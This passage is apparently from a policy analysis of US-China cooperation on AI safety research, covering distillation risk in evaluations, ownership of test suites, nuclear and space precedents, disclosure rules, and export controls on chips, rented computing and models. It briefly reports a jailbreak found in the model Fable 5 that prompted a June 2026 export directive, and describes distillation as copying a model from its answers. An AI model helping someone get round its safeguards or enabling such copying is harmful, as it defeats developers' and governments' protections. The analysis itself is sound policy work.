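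This dispute makes safety research harder because distillation requires only a model's answers, which outside evaluators also collect. They send the model many difficult prompts and save the replies, which could later serve as training data. A test with 10,000 questions, each asked ten times to even out chance variation, takes 100,000 queries, as many as in the attack Google described. Evaluators may also want full answers to hard problems and higher usage limits, which would be just as useful to someone copying the model.

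A contract could forbid the evaluators to train on the replies, but an American company would struggle to check whether a laboratory in Beijing was obeying it. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, has called industrial-scale distillation "a serious national security threat", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. A company that takes this view has little reason to open an account for a Chinese laboratory, however honest its scientists are. The company could run the scientists' test itself and send back only the scores, but the scientists would have to trust those scores.

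### A visiting researcher, a test suite and a software tool

Suppose a researcher from a Chinese government metrology institute spends a year at an American government laboratory, on a visit approved by reviewers in Washington. The researcher helps write a test suite of 500 questions with answers and a scoring guide, and also works on a software tool that runs tests and calculates the margin of error.

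If the American laboratory planned the work alone, its policies determine who owns the suite and the tool, unless the two institutions agreed otherwise before the visit. The laboratory will most likely own both. If the institutions planned the project together and people from both sides wrote the material, the institutions own it jointly. Each can then use and license it in its own country, but they need to agree on terms for licensing it to a company in Singapore. In either case, both governments may distribute an article about the suite under a free licence. That licence probably does not cover the tool, because the annex does not list software or datasets among the publications to which it applies.

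The laboratory keeps any code it wrote before the visit. If the researcher improves the tool after returning home, the improvement will normally belong to the Chinese institute. If the host is a university or a company, the annex does not apply, because the 2024 protocol limits the agreement to work between the two governments. The host's policies and any contract then determine who owns the results, so the two institutions should settle ownership before the researcher starts work.

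The partners can avoid most of these questions by agreeing in advance to release the suite and the tool under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The copyright owner then can't shut the other partner out or charge it for using the work. An open licence also avoids a transfer of ownership, which can require official clearance in China if the state has a stake in an invention. Publication also takes most such material outside US export rules.

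The US-China Clean Energy Research Center's partners drafted their first joint intellectual property agreement only in 2017, according to *CERC BEE Drafts Groundbreaking Joint IP Agreement* (2017), an announcement from the Center's buildings team. The agreement covered a free, open-source tool for auditing the energy use of buildings. The partners still had to set terms for background property because they were building on an existing tool from the American company Johnson Controls. An open licence for an AI testing tool would likewise have to respect the rights in any older code it contains.

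Open release has two drawbacks. Publishing an invention can prevent it from being patented, particularly in China, so an institution that wants a patent should apply first. Also, once the 500 questions are online, developers can train their models on them, so the partners may prefer to publish the tool and the scoring guide but keep the questions private.

Some safety outputs, such as statistical methods for comparing scores, scoring guides, standard ways of reporting a test, and attempts to replicate published experiments, have so little commercial value that ownership hardly matters. They become more useful as more people adopt them, since a scoring guide that only one laboratory uses can't settle a disagreement between two. Test results on open-weight models are also fairly safe to share, because anyone with enough computing power can produce them. Ownership matters much more for training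 methods that make a model more reliable and techniques that bring out its best performance, because a company can build them into a product. A large collection of a closed model's answers is valuable for the same reason, even if researchers collected it only to study safety.

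## What security fears did to earlier cooperation

Good ownership rules don't help if a government decides that an exchange is itself dangerous. Security fears stopped some work between American and Chinese specialists in nuclear material security, reactor safety and space, while closely related work in each field continued.

### The weapons laboratories

In the 1990s American nuclear weapons laboratories began showing their Chinese counterparts how to guard plutonium and enriched uranium. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the programme began. Siegfried Hecker helped found it and directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

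The Chinese hosts suggested eight subjects in October 1994, among them shock-wave physics and laser fusion. The State Department limited the work to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and six US agencies supervised it. Each side paid its own costs. Prindle, a project manager at Sandia, another of the weapons laboratories, stresses in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998) that no American money went to China.

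The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in summer 1998. The Chinese side supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material and instruments to measure it. The Americans brought sensors, a computer to control entry and alarms, and accounting software. The year before, 18 scientists had travelled 28 hours from the academy's main site in Sichuan to hear how American weapons scientists help their government decide which nuclear exports to restrict.

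China also turned down an American proposal to study seismic signals from mines in both countries so that monitors would not mistake a mining blast for a nuclear test. Prindle reports that the institute that had run China's tests refused because the data might help others work out the size of past explosions. The institute had reason to worry. Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, had visited China's test site in the early 1980s and taken rock samples home for the laboratory to analyse. According to Yanliang Pan, a nuclear policy researcher, what American visitors learned about the site's geology and tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

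The programme ended because of a congressional investigation. In 1998 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox began looking into Loral and Hughes, two American companies whose satellites flew on Chinese rockets, and that October it extended the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. An informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China held details of the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US weapons. In March 1999 *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

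A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah assessed the damage for the intelligence agencies. It agreed that China had obtained classified information by spying and had probably sped up its weapons work as a result. But it thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel, which was not defending a programme of its own, also wanted a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, which it thought might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation. Hecker, who is defending his own programme, says that Washington ignored this advice.

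American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and China broke off all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When relations improved in 2003, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial", and the letter never went out. Hecker learned that the Cox report had hurt the Chinese scientists too, because many people in China believed its claim that they had relied on stolen secrets.

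Work on guarding nuclear material resumed, but mainly with the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body that had hosted the 1998 demonstration. The two sides held another demonstration there in 2005 and improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive sources before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. They also built a training centre for nuclear security in Beijing, which opened in 2016. Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts, including some from the weapons academy (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). In July 2026 American and Chinese specialists met at the Beijing centre for unofficial talks, although Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a co-organiser, writes that official channels are down.

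The losses from the break are hard to measure. Hecker believes the civilian institute passed good practice on to the weapons sites, but he admits the Americans can't be sure because they lost direct contact. He also regrets losing a view into China's weapons programme. That view had been limited. During the week his delegation spent with the academy in October 1994, China carried out a nuclear test, and he did not know about it at the time.

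### The reactor regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its Chinese counterpart, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, have worked together for much longer. Their implementing protocol under the science agreement dates from 1981, according to NRC slides (2012). Pan writes that by the late 1980s Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the NRC and American laboratories, and that many later took senior posts in China.

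China then bought four AP1000 reactors, a design from the American company Westinghouse that no one had yet built. Dunn Lee told the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the Chinese regulator wanted "immediate and extensive cooperation" on reviewing the design and overseeing construction (*Proposed Plan for Cooperation with China on the AP1000*, 2007). The NRC agreed to a memorandum on the reactor's safety in May 2007 (*NRC Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with China on the AP1000*, NRC, 2007).

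Experience from licensing and building the Chinese reactors later informed the construction of two AP1000s in the US state of Georgia. At a workshop in Beijing in November 2019, the American delegation was particularly interested in how China was regulating AP1000s already in operation, according to the International Regulatory Development Partnership, an NRC programme.

By then Washington had tightened its controls. In 2016 prosecutors had charged China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, with conspiring to obtain American nuclear know-how without permission. The Justice Department also accused Chinese hackers of stealing from Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of the same technology. A White House review followed, and the Energy Department announced a new policy on 11 October 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports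 to China* (2018) sets out how it sorts requests:

- Officials start from approval for new technology that improves the safety of operating reactors, subject to a technical analysis and an assessment of the recipient.
- They start from refusal for small modular reactors cooled by ordinary water, for more advanced designs, and for most other new technology transfers.
- They also start from refusal for almost anything that China General Nuclear or its subsidiaries want.

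Under a presumption of refusal, the government can approve an export only if it finds and enforces measures that sufficiently reduce the risk of proliferation. The policy ended several commercial ventures, including a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor in China. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then stopped shipments of radioactive material to China General Nuclear in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021). In 2025, during a trade war, the Commerce Department suspended licences to export nuclear power plant equipment to China, according to Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China*.

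The regulators kept talking through the change of policy. They signed a new protocol in August and September 2018, according to the State Department's *Atomic energy* (2018), weeks before the Energy Department's announcement. The Beijing workshop took place 13 months after the announcement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists China among its 50 partner countries, but the list doesn't show how much the two sides still do together.

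### Space

NASA had done little with China before April 2011, when Representative Frank Wolf, who chaired the subcommittee that funds NASA, added a ban to a spending law. Wolf objected to Chinese espionage and human rights abuses, and to the military's role in China's space programme. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress has kept renewing, bars NASA from spending money on any bilateral activity with China or a Chinese-owned company, and from hosting official Chinese visitors. The ban also covers the White House science office, which leads the science agreement on the American side. That office met Chinese officials anyway in May 2011, and GAO found that it had broken the law. The administration replied that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy.

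Two of the ban's three main exceptions are for multilateral work and for Chinese individuals who don't represent their government or a Chinese company. The multilateral exception covers projects such as the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a particle detector with Chinese participants that the US Energy Department sponsored. A space shuttle carried it to the International Space Station a month after the ban became law. The exception for individuals came up in 2013, when NASA turned Chinese astronomers away from a conference. Wolf himself told the agency that it had misread the law, and NASA let them apply again.

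The third exception allows bilateral work if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress, 30 days ahead, that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or data that matter to national or economic security. NASA must also certify that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. Within these limits, NASA observed a Chinese landing site on the Moon in 2019 and exchanged orbital data with China in 2021, when both countries had spacecraft around Mars. In 2023 it cleared the researchers it funds to apply for Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back.

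In September 2025 NASA went beyond the ban and shut Chinese citizens with US visas out of its buildings and computer networks. A month later a NASA official said that China's space agency had, for the first time, warned NASA of a possible collision between their satellites and offered to move its own.

### Subject, institution or political moment

| | Weapons laboratories | Reactor regulators | Space |
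|---|---|---|---|
| What they exchanged | Methods and equipment for guarding nuclear material | Safety reviews, training, operating experience | Little before 2011; since then mainly orbital data and observations |
| Who objected | Cox Committee, later China's weapons officials | Security officials and prosecutors, mostly to reactor sales | Representative Wolf and Congress |
| What ended | Direct work between the laboratories | Joint reactor development and many exports | Bilateral programmes and official visits |
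| What lasted | Work with civilian institutes and universities | Meetings between regulators | Multilateral science, certified exceptions, collision warnings |

The subject of the work explains part of this pattern. The 2018 policy favoured safety improvements over new reactor designs, and collision warnings have continued despite a ban on nearly everything else NASA could do with China. But the subject can't have been decisive for the laboratories' programme. It dealt with the same subject before and after the Cox report, yet it ended at the weapons academy and resumed at the civilian institute.

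That makes the institution the better explanation for the first case, and it also helps explain the others. China General Nuclear faced a presumption of refusal, even for requests that might have been approved for another Chinese company. The Energy Department could sponsor an experiment with Chinese physicists in the same spring that Congress barred NASA from working directly with China.

Political events mostly determined when cooperation ended. Congress had already suspended nuclear cooperation with China after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) calls the 2018 nuclear policy the "opening salvo" of a wider American strategy of denying China technology. Some contact continued even when relations were poor. An NRC commissioner visited China in 2001, while the weapons laboratories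 were still cut off. The laboratories failed to resume their programme even when Washington and Beijing were on friendly terms.

Three cases are too few to settle the question, especially since sensitive subjects and sensitive institutions usually go together. But they suggest choosing a civilian partner and a subject, such as testing or accident prevention, that doesn't require either side to reveal how it designs its systems. Finding a civilian partner may be harder in AI than in reactor safety. American officials were already worried about China's integration of civilian and military technology when they reviewed nuclear cooperation in 2015, and a Chinese university that tests AI models may also have military contracts.

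### What American researchers must disclose

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics were about whether they had told a university or funding agency about their ties to China. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, and 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about payments from a Chinese recruitment programme, but prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It denied that prejudice had driven the cases but accepted that the programme had created that impression.

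The disclosure rules have outlasted the prosecutions. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 requires applicants for federal research money to declare other funding, foreign posts and any part in foreign talent programmes, which governments use to recruit scientists abroad. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of "malign" talent programmes from federally funded projects. A programme can count as malign if, for example, it requires a scientist to hide the arrangement or pass on intellectual property without permission. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funds must have research security programmes.

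None of this forbids joint papers. Under the 2022 act, agencies' policies on talent programmes should not stop scientists from publishing research that is not subject to controls or joining open and reciprocal international projects, with an exception for certain organisations that the government considers a threat. An American who writes a paper on AI testing with a colleague in Shanghai can usually keep a federal grant, but must list an unpaid visiting post at the colleague's university on the form.

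Congress has considered going much further. In 2025 the House put the SAFE Research Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently collaborated, including as co-authors, with people connected to certain Chinese institutions. The final law that December left the act out. House appropriators also wanted to revive the China Initiative, but the spending law of January 2026 did not do so. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with Chinese organisations.

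A law passed in December 2024 already bars most Chinese citizens from the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories unless they have a waiver. Hecker adds that a recent House report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit research funded by American taxpayers, and he thinks the report sounds "alarmingly like the Cox Report".

### What may leave China

Chinese scientists once had more freedom than the current rules suggest. In 1994 the director of the weapons academy could approve foreign visits and scientific partnerships himself, as long as they complied with Chinese law. Ten years later the academy's former head told Hecker that government officials would have a key role in any new work with the Americans.

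China's Data Security Law of 2021 and its regulations require a government security review before anyone sends "important data" abroad. The term covers data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Large transfers of personal information also need a review. Under rules from March 2024, data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither important data nor personal information. A table of test scores for an open-weight model should qualify, but logs of real user conversations might not. Government-funded scientists must also give their data to their institution before publishing in a foreign journal that requires the data.

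Since September 2021, China has prohibited people from giving undisclosed software vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's AI model found a flaw in a widely used American program, the laboratory could tell the program's maker but not an American safety institute.

China's revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data "related to national security and interests". These terms are so broad that a cautious university may refuse to share a harmless dataset.

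China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. In 2020 it added several kinds of AI to the licensed group, including voice interfaces and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. A Chinese company that wanted to show American testers how its voice assistant works might therefore need a licence. Pan points out that China set up its controls on dual-use exports in the 1990s under American pressure and with American help, and now uses them to threaten the supply of rare earths.

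In China, people with access to state secrets need permission to go abroad, and may still need it for a time after leaving their posts. Hecker says travel became so difficult for his Chinese partners after 2013 that most of the Stanford workshops had to take place in China. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials when they returned. American organisers who want senior Chinese AI scientists at a meeting may do better to hold it in Singapore or online.

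### The security case and its cost

Real losses support the case for the American rules. China obtained classified warhead information, and a consultant pleaded guilty in the China General Nuclear affair. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 2019 China cut off access to U.S.-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan. Disclosure rules are a moderate response to such risks because they let a funding agency see who else is paying a scientist without forbidding the work.

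The known thefts are a weaker argument for ending formal exchanges. The Justice Department blamed hackers for the Westinghouse losses, and the China General Nuclear consultant worked outside the legal framework for nuclear cooperation. Nobody has proved where the warhead information came from, so it may have leaked through the laboratories. But Hecker says no one has substantiated the sensational claims about Los Alamos in almost thirty years.

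Security fears appear to have reduced joint publications. CSIS reports that the number of US-Chinese papers has fallen since 2018, while China's collaboration with the European Union has kept growing. The pandemic and China's data rules also affected Europeans, so they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. CSIS adds that American scientists did not make up for the lost Chinese partnerships by working more with other countries.

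The rules seem to deter even people who are allowed to cooperate. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 65% said they were worried about collaborating with China. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the China Initiative, ran the survey, and the most worried scientists may have been the most likely to answer. Even so, scientists of Chinese descent are the most likely to have the language skills and contacts that joint AI safety research would need.

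## How export controls reach chips, models and people

Research security rules mostly let American scientists work with Chinese colleagues as long as they disclose it. Export controls can stop a project before it begins, because someone must apply for a government licence and may be refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs most of these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. For decades the controls applied mainly to goods, software and technical information that crossed a border. In 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to rented computing and, for 18 days in June, to people typing questions into two AI models.

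### How an exporter works out whether it needs a licence

An exporter may need a licence because of what the item is and where it is going, because of who will receive it, or because of how it will be used.

1. *What is the item?* The Commerce Control List sorts controlled goods, software and technology into numbered entries. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090. Most other items that the regulations cover but the list doesn't mention fall into a residual class called EAR99, and usually need no licence.
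2. *Where is it going?* The entry determines which countries require a licence. China, including Hong Kong, belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.
3. *Who will receive it?* Some organisations need a licence for things that their neighbours can buy freely. For advanced chips, the location of the buyer's head office matters as well.
4. *What will they use it for?* Weapons, military intelligence and certain supercomputers can all trigger a requirement, even for an otherwise ordinary item.
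5. *How will BIS treat the application?* Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they start without that expectation. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Deemed exports and the Entity List

US export regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This is called a deemed export. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before a Chinese engineer on its staff can read a controlled design file. If the engineer has since become a Canadian citizen, the company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the file to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to lawful permanent residents of the United States.

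Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out limits to the rule. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Deemed exports also don't include object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs, so the engineer may be allowed to run a program even if they aren't allowed to read its source code.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. For many of them, the requirement extends to EAR99 items, which normally need no licence. BIS added the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019. It added Zhipu AI, now Z.AI, in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, that March. The list also includes universities with military ties, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology.

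DeepSeek was not on the Entity List in October 2025. BIS then made no additions until at least July 2026, the longest gap since 2008 according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global. An organisation's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence of how Washington regards it. Listing restricts what Americans may supply to an organisation but doesn't forbid them from talking to it.

In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it soon suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A team that deals with a subsidiary of a listed organisation now also has to check whether BIS has extended the suspension.

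### What chips China can buy

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and revised them a year later. Since 17 November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply such chips to companies based in China, or with a parent company there, wherever the chips are going. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and on more chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

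In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China by moving Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence.

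Officials will consider an application on these terms only if the sale meets several conditions. The seller must certify that the sale will not delay American orders and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the seller must list remote users from China and seven other places.

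The easier terms apply only to chips that go directly from the United States to users in China. A Chinese company's office in Germany still faces a presumption of denial. After the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether such offices needed a licence at all, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that they did.

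### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A company that cannot buy chips can rent time on chips that someone else owns. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve Chinese customers using chips that its owner could not have sold to them.

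Pressure to close this gap grew with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that BIS issued its rule on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Export rules are not usually made this way, which makes the next one harder to predict.

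BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are for a data centre that gives companies based in China, or with a parent there, access to a "significant" amount of computing. The same applies to the other D:5 countries and Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the test works:

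- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Since an H200 has a TPP below 21,000, it would take more than 570 of them to cross the threshold.
- Data centres count together if a network links them so that they share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole.
- The requirement can arise later. If an operator starts with German customers and then gives Chinese ones more than the threshold, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

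BIS will review these applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, but its summary lists no exemption for safety research.

Under the official text, the rule regulates the supply of chips to data centres according to whom those data centres serve, so the licensing duty falls on the chip supplier or the data centre, not on the researcher who logs in from Shanghai. Some accounts overstate the rule's reach. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm of that name, describes BIS as treating remote access itself as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

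Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach forbidden destinations. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

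The parts of the rule take effect at different times:

| What happens | Date |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement begins for new supplies to data centres above the threshold | 19 November 2026 |
| Licence requirement begins for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Deadline for qualifying shipments already on their way | 21 December 2026 |
| Public comments close | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold to obtain a licence | 17 February 2027 |

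A data centre that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions". According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. It expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them abroad.

### Model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the Diffusion Rule, also created the first control specifically on model weights. The control, entry 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but not open-weight models.

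The control on model weights never had much practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted entry 4E091. No entry on the control list now names model weights.

Sending an unreleased model to someone in China is still legally risky because, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone access to a model's weights is probably a release of technology. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the control list, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

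### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

In an is-informed letter, BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that no public rule restricts. BIS usually sends these letters to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Broader public restrictions often follow.

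The letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed on 12 June was far wider. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether that person was in China, Canada or California.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time and cut off every customer the same day, though its other models remained available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice. An online service may know where its customers are, but the order depended on citizenship and immigration status. For example, a Canadian and an American working in the same Seattle office might have identical accounts.

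Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A researcher at Amazon had found one in Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive passed on the warning, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but by its account the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders had little evidence to test either side's view.

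The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

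Nobody outside the government knows what would bring the controls back. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing in July that an is-informed letter does not need the sign-off from other departments that an export licence does. He also warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models if developers bypass the voluntary scheme, set up in June, for showing them to the government before release. He did not say how capable a model would have to be for BIS to use those tools.

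### Is answering a prompt an export?

The June order relied on the assumption that Anthropic exports something when it lets a foreigner use Fable. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged that assumption in court on 23 June. Mayer Brown and the Harvard Law Review essay both find the government's case doubtful. That case depends on several premises, some much weaker than others.

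The model has to be something the regulations control. They define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and the letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was required. Commerce might be able to fix this with a more careful letter, especially if it based the control on the weights.

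Showing that the user *receives* the controlled item is much harder, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the user gets text. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of software as not being an export if the user received no code or controlled technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In 2016, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

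Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House and would give BIS power over remote access. The firm argues that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. The bill is only modest evidence, and weaker than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

Commerce could reply that access to a model is as good as possession, because a rival can distill it by training a new model on enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to object code, from which a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code. The regulations still don't count releasing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less helpful for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, though those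 users don't receive the model's code. Distillation also takes a huge number of queries, so it better justifies restricting suspicious accounts than stopping a Canadian customer from asking one question.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested treating a model's individual answers as technology. This avoids the difficulty about access, because the user clearly receives the answer. The argument is strong if the answer contains, for example, the information needed to make a controlled weapon component. It can't easily justify the June order, which restricted the two models as a whole, including their answers on harmless subjects such as cooking.

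Finally, Commerce needs legal authority to restrict everyone the letter covered. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, which is an unusual basis for excluding Canadians. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Sanctions law, which the Treasury administers, already covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials" and has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

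Under current regulations, an ordinary answer to a foreign user is probably not an export. The November rule is consistent with this, since BIS controlled the supply of chips and did not declare renting out computing power to be an export in itself. But this legal argument did not protect users in June, because Anthropic complied within hours, long before a judge could have considered the matter.

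### What the controls do to a research team

Suppose universities in Pittsburgh, Shanghai and Singapore want to study how AI models behave in long tests. The Pittsburgh group needs no export licence for chips it uses in the United States. A supplier could apply to sell H200s to the Shanghai group, but the licence conditions suit a company ordering thousands of chips better than a department that wants eight. Officials would reject the application if the university were a military user or on the Entity List, unless they saw a reason to make an exception.

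The Shanghai group could rent chips abroad instead. Fifty H200s are far below the November threshold. However, Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to a data centre's service to Chinese companies, in the plural, so the group's chips may be counted together with those of much larger customers. An operator close to the limit might turn away all its Chinese customers to avoid applying for a licence. The group may not be exempt as a university either, because BIS refers to "companies" in one part of its text and any "entity" in another.

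Singapore, a natural meeting place for the two sides, has become less convenient for hosting a shared computing cluster. A university there is not an American company, so its supplier now needs a licence to provide it with advanced chips, even if no Chinese researcher will use them. If the cluster gave Chinese institutions access above the threshold, that access would also need permission.

The June letter affected access to models most for the groups in Pittsburgh and Singapore. The Shanghai group had little to lose because Anthropic already restricted its models in China. But a team halfway through a test of Fable 5 on 12 June would have had to stop, including its American members, and could not have resumed until July. It would then have had to check whether the model had changed, since even a small change to the safeguards can alter the results. The team could have kept running an open-weight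 model already on its own computers.

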